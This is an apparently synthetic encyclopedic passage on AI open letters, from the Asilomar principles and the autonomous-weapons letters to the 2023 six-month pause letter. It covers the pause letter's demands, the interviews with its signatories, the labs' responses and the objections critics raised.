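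The first 18 principles cover topics such as research funding, privacy and human control, and the 18th is that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories went further than those of 2015 in the remaining five, which are headed "Longer-term Issues".

Principle 21 is the only one that names catastrophic or existential risks. It calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a person who thought extinction very unlikely could still agree to a serious effort to prevent it. Principle 22, on recursive self-improvement, would place systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves under "strict safety and control measures".

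Principle 23 would allow people to develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity. This sets a condition on development, whereas FLI asked for a prohibition in 2025. None of the 23 principles has a deadline or anyone to enforce it.

The organizers of the pause letter and others have since cited the Asilomar principles. ACR 96, a 2023 California legislative resolution, reproduces all 23, though such resolutions do not bind developers. Belfield counted more than a dozen sets of AI principles from other groups after Asilomar, but those groups may not have been following FLI's example.

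### Two letters against autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons began before AI researchers wrote their first letter about them. A coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in early 2013. Late that year, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to begin discussing autonomous weapons.

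The first letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). Its backers announced it on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who helped start it, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that he hoped to "help move the UN talks along".

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would cover an armed quadcopter that finds and kills people who match a description, but not a cruise missile or a drone whose pilot chooses the target.

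The researchers who signed the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons expected such weapons to be feasible within years. They argued that the weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, would need no scarce raw materials, so once one major power developed them, others would mass-produce them and some would reach terrorists and dictators. The signatories called these weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They also acknowledged a professional motive, because AI weapons could turn the public against their whole field.

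Nearly 14,000 people signed the letter within days, by Gizmodo's count, and the total on FLI's page has since reached 34,378. The signatories included Hawking, Musk, Noam Chomsky and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Only 2,981 of the first 20,171 were AI or robotics researchers, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015).

Critics raised several objections to a ban:

- The philosopher Jai Galliott called the letter "misguided" and "reckless". The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, Walsh's reply, lists his arguments, among them that no robot can really kill without human intervention.
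- Evan Ackerman, a technology journalist, argued that nobody could prevent armed robots from existing, so it would be better to make them ethical. He asked whether they might cause fewer casualties than human soldiers.
- Simpson, in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, preferred regulation through arms control. He is an Oxford philosopher and a former Royal Marine.

The signatories had partly anticipated the argument about casualties, writing that a country that risks fewer of its own soldiers may go to war more readily. Atkinson's foundation had argued that a ban would harm AI research and national security. Russell and Tegmark answered that the bans on biological and chemical weapons had not harmed biology, chemistry or American security. Their answer does not settle whether inspectors could tell a banned robot from a permitted one.

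Walsh organized another letter two years later, from the founders of robotics and AI companies, to show that industry shared the researchers' concern. According to news reports, 116 founders from 26 countries signed it, while the page for the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) lists 110 signatures. Musk signed again, as did Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and Yoshua Bengio.

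The founders were vaguer than the researchers had been. In *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2017), they offered technical advice and asked governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", without using the word "ban". Fortune (2017) noted that the press release did call for a ban, and FLI's own report was titled *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017). A founder who wanted only stricter rules could therefore have signed the letter and been reported as calling for a ban.

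Ryan Gariepy, the first founder to sign, had doubts about verification. In IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he said he knew of no technical feature that makes a weapon fully autonomous and that an outsider could easily audit. He suggested records that would trace each attack to the person who authorized it. Mary-Anne Williams, an Australian roboticist who had signed in 2015, now thought a ban would be hard to enforce and could leave countries that obeyed it vulnerable to those that did not.

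### The UN talks up to November 2026

In December 2016, 123 countries agreed to hold formal discussions on autonomous weapons, and 19 of them already wanted a ban. The talks were due to open on 21 August 2017, the day Walsh released the founders' letter in Melbourne. The UN had already called off the meeting because a few states had not paid their dues, and Walsh complained to IEEE Spectrum that the shortfall was only a few hundred thousand dollars. When the talks eventually went ahead, opposition from the United States, Russia and a few others kept them from getting as far as drafting a ban, according to Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger*.

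On 21 November 2026, 13 years after first taking up the subject, the treaty's 128 members agreed to start developing international rules over the next two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and every decision required consensus, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "elaborate", as The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported.

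The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse", and campaigners said the mandate had been watered down. By then alarm was growing over the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The signatories of 2015 had been right that the weapons were only years away, but governments had not met their request to prevent the arms race.

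Participants give the letters some credit for getting attention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) welcomed the researchers' letter as adding support to its movement. Belfield calls open letters a key tactic in an effort that put autonomous weapons "firmly on the international agenda", but acknowledges that the effort had not been enough to win a ban by 2020. AI researchers also lobbied diplomats in person and helped with viral videos, so nobody can isolate the letters' effect. The letters cannot have started the UN process, which began almost two years before the first of them. Neither of the news agency reports on the 2026 agreement mentions them, though a short report might omit an eleven-year-old letter even if it had mattered.

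Letters from people who could withhold their work brought faster responses. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology over its links with an arms company, and the institute soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The same month, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the US Defense Department. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract.

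## The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023). On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly more capable model. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated its open letter 22 March.

### What the signatories claimed and asked for

The signatories wrote that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that no one, not even their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They quoted FLI's Asilomar principles on the need to plan carefully for advanced AI, and said this planning was not happening. As evidence that AI already competed with people at general tasks, they cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in the model.

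The letter then poses four rhetorical questions. Should people let machines fill the news and the internet with propaganda? Should they automate every job, even the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of civilization? Chatbots could already add to propaganda and job losses in 2023, but nobody had built a machine that could replace humanity. The letter does not use the word "extinction", though the question about nonhuman minds comes closest to the idea.

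The signatories said that developers should build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. They also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories responded, "We agree. That point is now."

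The letter called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months, starting immediately and including "all key actors". If that failed, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors, to ensure that new systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". As a precedent for this standard, a footnote cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That standard is much lower, since a developer could argue that a risk was reasonable without proving that the system was safe.

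The signatories also asked developers to work with policymakers on at least seven governance measures:

- new regulators dedicated to AI;
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and similar methods for identifying synthetic material and tracing leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical safety research;
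- institutions to handle economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute admitted that the governance measures the letter called for would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would "help channel the political will" for them. On 12 April it published fuller recommendations in *Policymaking in the Pause*. None of the seven measures required labs to pause training.

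To show that a pause was possible, the signatories pointed to human cloning, inheritable changes to human DNA, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses or bacteria more dangerous in order to study them. Like recombinant DNA, these are weak precedents because no large company depended on them for its main product.

### Why "more powerful than GPT-4" was hard to define or check

Kahn (2023) noted in Fortune the day the news broke that the signatories had not defined what they meant by a model's power. FLI's FAQs did not resolve this, because they described the request as a pause on models "larger" than GPT-4 but then suggested measuring power by the total computation used in training.

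A model's power, its size and the computation used to train it are different things. Developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, which is too late to decide whether to train it. They can estimate the computation beforehand, so a lab could at least obey a limit on it. Computation was also a fair guide to power in 2023, when models trained with more of it were usually more capable.

But FLI named no figure, and OpenAI had kept the relevant one secret. In the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, Akhil (2023) complained that OpenAI had broken with normal practice by withholding details about GPT-4. A rival that wanted to comply therefore couldn't tell whether its next model would exceed the limit.

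Better methods can also produce a more capable model with the same computation, or an equally capable model with less. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, made this point in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He said developers were making up for "incredibly lousy software" by using far more hardware than the task needed, whereas a human brain runs on about 20 watts. If he was right, a fixed limit on computation would cover fewer dangerous models each year.

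The signatories also didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Kahn and WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) both pointed out. Tegmark later proposed monitoring the hardware. Few companies make the necessary chips, he said, and the data centers that house them use so much power that they are detectable from space. Governments could require chipmakers to know who their big buyers are. This would show inspectors where the chips were, but not whether they were training a new model or running an old one.

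### Who wrote it and who signed first

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist, had won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. The other signatories learned of the text only when FLI asked them to sign. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) names Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, as the organizer, and Albergotti says that Tegmark helped lead the effort.

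FLI had planned to keep the letter private until a set release time, but someone shared it on social media early, and false names got onto the list of signatories. FLI's page dates the letter 22 March, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the institute Bengio founded, dates the signing to 29 March, the day the press picked up the story.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by late March 2023. The best known were Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who headed smaller AI companies, also signed. By 31 March, FLI counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories.

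Almost no one from the companies that could carry out the pause signed the letter. In *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, Mathews (2023) found a handful of signatories who said they worked at Google or Microsoft and none from OpenAI. FLI said that only "a very small pool of actors" could train a model beyond GPT-4. Nearly everyone who signed was therefore asking somebody else to stop, whereas Paul Berg and his colleagues had called for a pause in their own research in 1974.

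### The first week of press coverage

The letter got a lot of attention. By 31 March, the Financial Times, WIRED, The New York Times and "a dozen others" had covered it, according to FLI's newsletter. Fake images of Donald Trump's arrest and of the Pope in a puffer jacket were spreading online the week it came out, providing a ready example of at least one of its warnings.

The signatories' request covered only one kind of work at a few companies, but news coverage probably gave many readers the wrong idea of it. WIRED's headline described a pause on ChatGPT, though the signatories were content to leave ChatGPT on the market. Fortune called the proposal a "ban on creating powerful A.I." According to DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023), the signatories wanted AI developers to "pause their work".

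An early version of FLI's letter wrongly described GPT-5 as already in training. It asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5", and WIRED printed that wording. OpenAI replied that it was not training GPT-5, and the final letter omits the phrase.

Reporters doubted that the letter would lead to a pause. WIRED thought it unlikely that governments would impose a moratorium within six months, and Mathews wrote that a pause "may not be a realistic ask" of companies that had invested billions of dollars in their models. The press also reported criticism from AI researchers on the first day, and at least one signatory, Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University, asked FLI to remove his name a day after signing.

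### Why experts signed

Some signatories had doubts from the start. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told WIRED that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally worried about existential dangers. He wanted people to get some experience with one model before companies raced to build the next.

Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023), looked into such doubts that spring for a course paper, *Why They're Worried*. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public, and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They asked each for a 30-minute interview and offered a written questionnaire to those without the time. From 143 emails they received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. These came from five continents and included company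 executives and professors of computer science, psychiatry and law. All of them approved how the students had represented their views.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. Some didn't like the request. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had made the wrong request and given the wrong reasons for it. Moshe Vardi, of Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". An anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Others favored a pause but weren't very confident it would happen.

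What they shared was a belief that companies were developing AI too fast. Struckman and Kupiec found that they had signed to get this across to three groups:

- **Developers.** Many interviewees blamed competition rather than bad intentions. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Perilli doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build general AI would let a group of researchers get in their way.
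- **Regulators.** Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.
- **The public.** James Koppel, a software researcher and one of the few who worried most about existential risk, said he would do a lot to persuade even one person to take AI risks more seriously.

Most interviewees did not expect an apocalypse. They talked about misinformation, fraud, people growing attached to chatbots, the power of a few companies, and the low-paid workers who label training data, and most raised job losses. Winfield thought that releasing products nobody understood was "just bad engineering", but Koppel argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity. The interviewees agreed that AI needed some regulation, but not on how much.

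A signature on the pause letter is therefore poor evidence that the signer feared extinction, or even wanted a pause. It is better evidence of a wish to slow down, though the sample limits this finding. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that their sample was tiny, and biased because it included only people who had signed. They could not learn how many other experts shared the worry but disliked the proposed pause. One such expert, Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, told Murray that he had not signed because the letter did not describe concrete dangers or offer actionable plans. About three-quarters of the people the students wrote to also did not contribute, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves.

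Timing could also have distorted the answers. Nearly all of them date from 20 April to 8 May, when it was already clear that the labs were carrying on, and people can easily say afterward that they never expected success. But some of the doubts are older. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist who signed on the first day, told Murray by early April that he was unsure a worldwide pause was possible but thought the letter was useful for raising awareness.

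### What the laboratories did over the next six months

No major lab announced a pause. Anthropic's spokesperson told Kahn it was "helpful" that people were starting to debate approaches to safety. In *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, Mollman (2023) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause a collective action problem, in which no company wants to stop alone. FLI had similarly believed that the labs would like a pause but felt pressure to keep going, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure.

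Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter more fully at an MIT event in April. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of it, and that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety between training and release. The signatories, however, wanted labs to wait before training. Altman also complained that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

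In June, Altman said that OpenAI had still not begun training GPT-5, according to Tech Newsday's *No GPT-5 yet, Altman says* (2023). By his account, OpenAI did not train GPT-4's successor for at least the first eleven weeks after the letter. That was close to what the signatories had asked for, but it doesn't show that they had persuaded anyone. Altman gave the large amount of remaining preparation as the reason, and rivals had no way to check what he said.

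AI development sped up after the letter. In October, Gizmodo (2023) compared the supposed pause to a "firing gun", noting that OpenAI had released more capable models and that Meta and Amazon had shifted resources into AI.

Musk went into AI development himself. He became a director of a new company, X.AI Corporation, on 9 March, almost two weeks before the date on the letter, according to a state filing that IndustryWeek reported. He had also reportedly bought thousands of processors for an AI project at Twitter. In June he told a conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his view on record. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’*, reported that he announced xAI on 12 July, with staff from Google DeepMind and Microsoft and with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety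 as an adviser. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of a rival company, Inflection AI, told Fortune (2023) that he looked "a little bit askance" at this.

The timing makes it fair to suspect that Musk signed to help xAI catch up, since a pause would have held back OpenAI while leaving a newcomer free to train models up to GPT-4's level. It does not prove that this was his motive, because he had been warning about AI since at least 2014. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer asked why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

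### How FLI judged the result

At the end of the six months, the Future of Life Institute published a review, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), which credited the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a signatory, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". He said that no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to revealing what data it trained on.

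Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main goal had been to let people voice their anxiety about AI without being branded Luddites, and that the response had overwhelmed him. In its March FAQs, however, FLI had called a pause by the racing companies "the central hope". The two statements are hard to reconcile, although a person can hope for something without expecting it. If the aim was only to start a conversation, the letter had all but succeeded once it reached the front pages, so it is fairer to judge the request and the publicity separately. The labs refused the request, but the publicity was a success, at least with the press. Hoffman told Axios that the organizers had damaged their credibility with AI developers by "virtue signaling".

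By then Aguirre had moved from asking for a pause to "slowing down" AI, a change Axios described as subtle. He told Axios he was "pretty hopeful" that a coming British summit was the best bet for doing so. A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and "if anything they have sped up". FLI had turned to the labs first in March 2023, but Aguirre now thought safety would have to be "imposed from the outside", and he asked lawmakers to do it.

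## Objections to the pause letter and the replies, spring 2023

Critics attacked the pause letter from opposite sides within days of its release. Researchers who study the harms of existing AI thought the signatories were worrying about machines that did not exist, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of extinction from AI for two decades, thought they underestimated the danger. Others objected that a pause could not work, would make AI more dangerous, or would mainly help OpenAI's rivals.

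### The charge of distracting from present harms

The letter opens by saying that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and a footnote lists 12 works in support. The first is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Four of its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms of AI are already here and come from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the harms they listed: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands.

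The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They rejected the idea that society's only choice is how fast to develop AI. They wanted people to decide what companies build, and for whom.

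The most detailed version of the objection is AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, which the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published in their newsletter. They agreed that misinformation, jobs and safety were serious concerns, but thought the signatories had picked the wrong version of each:

- The signatories feared automated propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that spreading propaganda is harder than writing it, and worried more about people trusting plausible errors. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found mistakes in 41 of them.
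- The signatories asked whether machines should take every job. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to companies that used artists' work without payment, and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT.
- The signatories feared losing control of civilization. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to chatbots that leaked confidential details, and to AI assistants that attackers could hijack to steal data or shut down systems. Existing models were already vulnerable.

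They added that a pause would do nothing about models already in use. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, made a similar complaint in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. She said the focus on long-term risks distracted from regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied in its FAQs that it was also concerned about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation, lost jobs and environmental damage. It said it had supported the EU's AI law and American action against misleading claims about AI, and argued that people could work on both present harms and future risks.

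This answers a charge of indifference better than the charge the critics had made, since an organization can care about two problems while its campaign draws attention to only one. The letter doesn't mention discrimination or the treatment of workers, but its signatories asked for auditing and liability, which would apply to existing systems, and wanted developers to focus on making today's models more accurate and transparent. Most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were mainly worried about nearer problems. The objection is therefore a fair description of the letter's emphasis but not of everything its signatories wanted. That spring, neither side had measured whether the emphasis drew attention away from present harms. Researchers later tested this in experiments.

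Kapoor and Narayanan also accused the signatories of "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticizes. The letter cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which had attracted attention for the model's scores on professional exams. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that exams designed for people reveal little about how useful a model is at work. That was a reasonable doubt about GPT-4, but it is a weaker argument against the pause, because the pause applied only to later models, which have become far more capable.

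### The complaint about citations

Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, objected to how FLI had used their research. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". His reply doesn't answer the objection about Stochastic Parrots, because the sentence citing it was about AI with human-competitive intelligence, an idea its authors had dismissed as hype.

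Dori-Hacohen's case is less clear-cut because her paper did link AI to existential threats. But it argued that present-day systems could worsen those threats by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do this. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work FLI had also cited, stood by the letter. The complaint shows that FLI was careless in claiming support, but it has no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea.

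### LeCun and Ng's case against a pause

On 7 April, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued against the pause to an online audience of thousands, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*.

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought a pause was much too early. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun said that machines would surpass people in every domain within the next few decades, but that nobody yet had a blueprint for such a machine. He compared safety work on these machines to designing seatbelts before anyone had built a car. Ng couldn't see how a six-month pause would help on what might be a 50-year journey, and thought it would delay useful tools for education and health care.

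This argument depends on a forecast that has held up poorly. LeCun said that language models "can't really plan at all", but they can now carry out long programming projects on their own. He may still be right that matching people at everything will take new methods, but there looks to be much less time to design safety measures than he and Ng supposed.

LeCun also wanted governments to regulate products but not research. He called delaying research "a new wave of obscurantism" and cited the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. Yet he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development rather than research. By that reasoning, a pause on more powerful GPT models would have restricted product development, which he was willing to regulate.

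LeCun differed from the signatories mainly over when to step in. He would stop a product once small trials had revealed real harm, as happened with early cars and aircraft, while the signatories wanted developers to stop before training the next model. Waiting for accidents is sensible if the first serious one will be small enough to learn from, which people who fear extinction doubt.

FLI had cited the biologists' meeting at Asilomar as a precedent. Ng thought it a poor one because an engineered virus might escape and no government could then contain it, whereas governments can order a company to shut down its servers. But such an order works only while the model stays on those servers. LeCun predicted in the same discussion that useful models would soon run on phones, and Kapoor and Narayanan had already pointed out that a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model could run on a 2020 laptop.

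Kapoor and Narayanan argued against attempting containment at all because language models were becoming cheap to build and the know-how was widespread. They were right about small models, but the signatories wanted to pause only the largest training runs, which few companies could afford.

Ng's practical objection was stronger. He said that asking competing labs to slow down did not seem "implementable", and the labs' refusal soon proved him right. He thought a government moratorium would be worse, since officials would be stopping a technology they didn't understand, and he called it "a terrible idea" in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). He was arguing that a compulsory pause would be unwise, which does not show that governments could not impose one.

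### China and less careful developers

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed the pause because he thought it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The South China Morning Post reported that he wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss "appropriate guardrails". The technology investor Daniel Petre likewise said there was "no way" China or Russia would stop if American companies did.

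FLI replied in its FAQs that nobody "wins" by building an AI system that they can't control, and that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. The first reply will persuade only someone who already thinks the next models might be uncontrollable. The second is reasonable for a pause of exactly six months, but the letter called for "at least" six, and FLI admitted that the rules it wanted would take longer to establish. The longer a pause lasted, the more it would depend on China joining. The signatories wanted it to include "all key actors" but did not say how to achieve this.

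The same problem arises between companies, since those most likely to obey a pause already take safety seriously. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, developed this argument later in 2023 in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She expected a pause to push research underground and into countries with looser rules. She also thought it would make safety research worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4.

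### The computing power that would build up

Belrose also worried that AI abilities might jump suddenly when the pause ended, which is known as the "hardware overhang" argument. Chips would keep improving during a pause on training, so once it ended, companies could immediately train models with much more computation than before. Progress that would have come in steps might come all at once, giving people less chance to find and fix problems along the way.

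The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, a company could buy about 19 percent more for the same money after six months, and nearly six times as much after five years. Any chips that companies stockpiled during the pause would add to this. Better chips alone would therefore have made only a small difference over the six months that the signatories requested, but the problem becomes serious for a pause of several years.

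*We're Not Ready* makes a related point, though it also says that training even slightly bigger models adds to the danger. Campaigners who ask for a full pause may get a partial one that stops large training runs but not better methods or new chip factories. Progress after the pause could then be "much faster than the default". The March letter asked for something close to this partial pause, since it covered training but not chip production.

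The overhang objection has two good replies. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for a past case in which a technology leapt ahead after a halt because its inputs had kept improving, and finds none. This is only mild evidence against a jump, since few technologies have depended so heavily on one input that improved so fast. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful from the claim that it makes a pause less useful than it seems. Even if much of the delay disappears afterward, researchers still get extra months. To show that a pause does harm, a critic must also show that the jump is dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit of that time.

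### Yudkowsky's objection that six months was too little

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the signatories were "asking for too little". In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But he expected that if anyone used anything like current methods to build an AI much smarter than people, everyone on Earth would die.

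He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that a superhuman AI without that care would use the world's resources, including people, for its own ends. In his view, humanity would lose any conflict with it as surely as a child loses to a chess computer, and nobody would survive to learn from the failure as engineers normally do. He thought solving the problem could take 30 years or more.

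He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computation anyone could use for training, lowering the cap over the years as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

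Yudkowsky's article came up at a White House press briefing, according to a comment on its forum copy, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*. Another commenter was alarmed that a leading figure in the movement wanted governments to commit in advance to striking nuclear powers. Yudkowsky replied to such critics in two addenda. He said he opposed using nuclear weapons first, and meant that countries should carry out a conventional strike even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force and that honest advocates should admit it. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

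Yudkowsky's plan at least answers the question about China that FLI had left open, but it risks nuclear war. The case for taking that risk depends on the premise that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, which Yudkowsky supported mainly with analogies. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent could want strict controls on AI and still think it reckless to risk a nuclear war over them.

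Yudkowsky's objection that six months was too short is harder to dismiss, and one can accept it without being as certain as he is. The signatories wanted new systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody had shown that researchers could reach that standard in six months. FLI later moved closer to his position. The 2025 superintelligence statement, which the Center for AI Safety described as building on the earlier letters, calls for a prohibition with no end date, though it does not propose airstrikes.

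### Competing interests

The complaint about interests extended to signatories other than Elon Musk. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* notes that signatories worked at many of the companies that a pause would have helped to catch up with OpenAI. Those companies would have benefited even if every signatory had acted in good faith.

Some critics suspected Musk of using the letter to slow down a competitor. His foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, and PC Gamer called it the institute's largest listed donor, although Vitalik Buterin's gift that year was far bigger. Reuters corrected a description of the foundation as FLI's primary donor to "a major donor". Tegmark told Reuters that the idea of Musk trying to slow down a competitor was "quite hilarious", and that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. He did not explain in that reply why Musk, who had just set up his own AI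 company, signed it.

A signatory's interests do not determine whether the warning was true, and here people's interests did not reliably predict which side they took. LeCun, for example, acknowledged that OpenAI had a lead. A pause would have given his employer, Meta, time to catch up, but he opposed it.

### The AAAI letter

In April, nineteen past, current and incoming leaders of the main scientific association for AI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), signed a milder alternative, in which they promised "a balanced perspective". They included Francesca Rossi of IBM, who was AAAI's president at the time, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Bart Selman, who had contributed to FLI's 2015 research letter.

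They wrote first about AI's benefits, such as cancer screening and predicting protein structures. Then they acknowledged its errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy and jobs, and usefulness to criminals. They did not mention extinction, loss of control or a pause. They asked governments to fund research on large models, encourage good risk assessment and "insightfully regulate applications". They asked companies to give university researchers access to their models and to be open about their safety work.

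Most of the pause letter's critics could have accepted the AAAI leaders' proposals. LeCun wanted regulation of products, and Kapoor and Narayanan wanted outside researchers to be able to study models that companies kept closed. The access request was also more practical than a pause, because a single company could grant it without waiting for its rivals. But the AAAI leaders set no deadline and did not say what anyone should do if a company was about to train a model it might be unable to control.

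### Whether the critics changed their minds

The best-known critics stayed close to their original positions. A week after the discussion with LeCun, Ng complained in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that "AI doomsayers" had captured the popular imagination. After the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he still didn't understand the concern, but asked for a conversation about which risks were realistic. That August, Bender restated her objection that warnings about the end of humanity distract from the harm AI already causes, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, written with the sociologist Alex Hanna for Scientific American.

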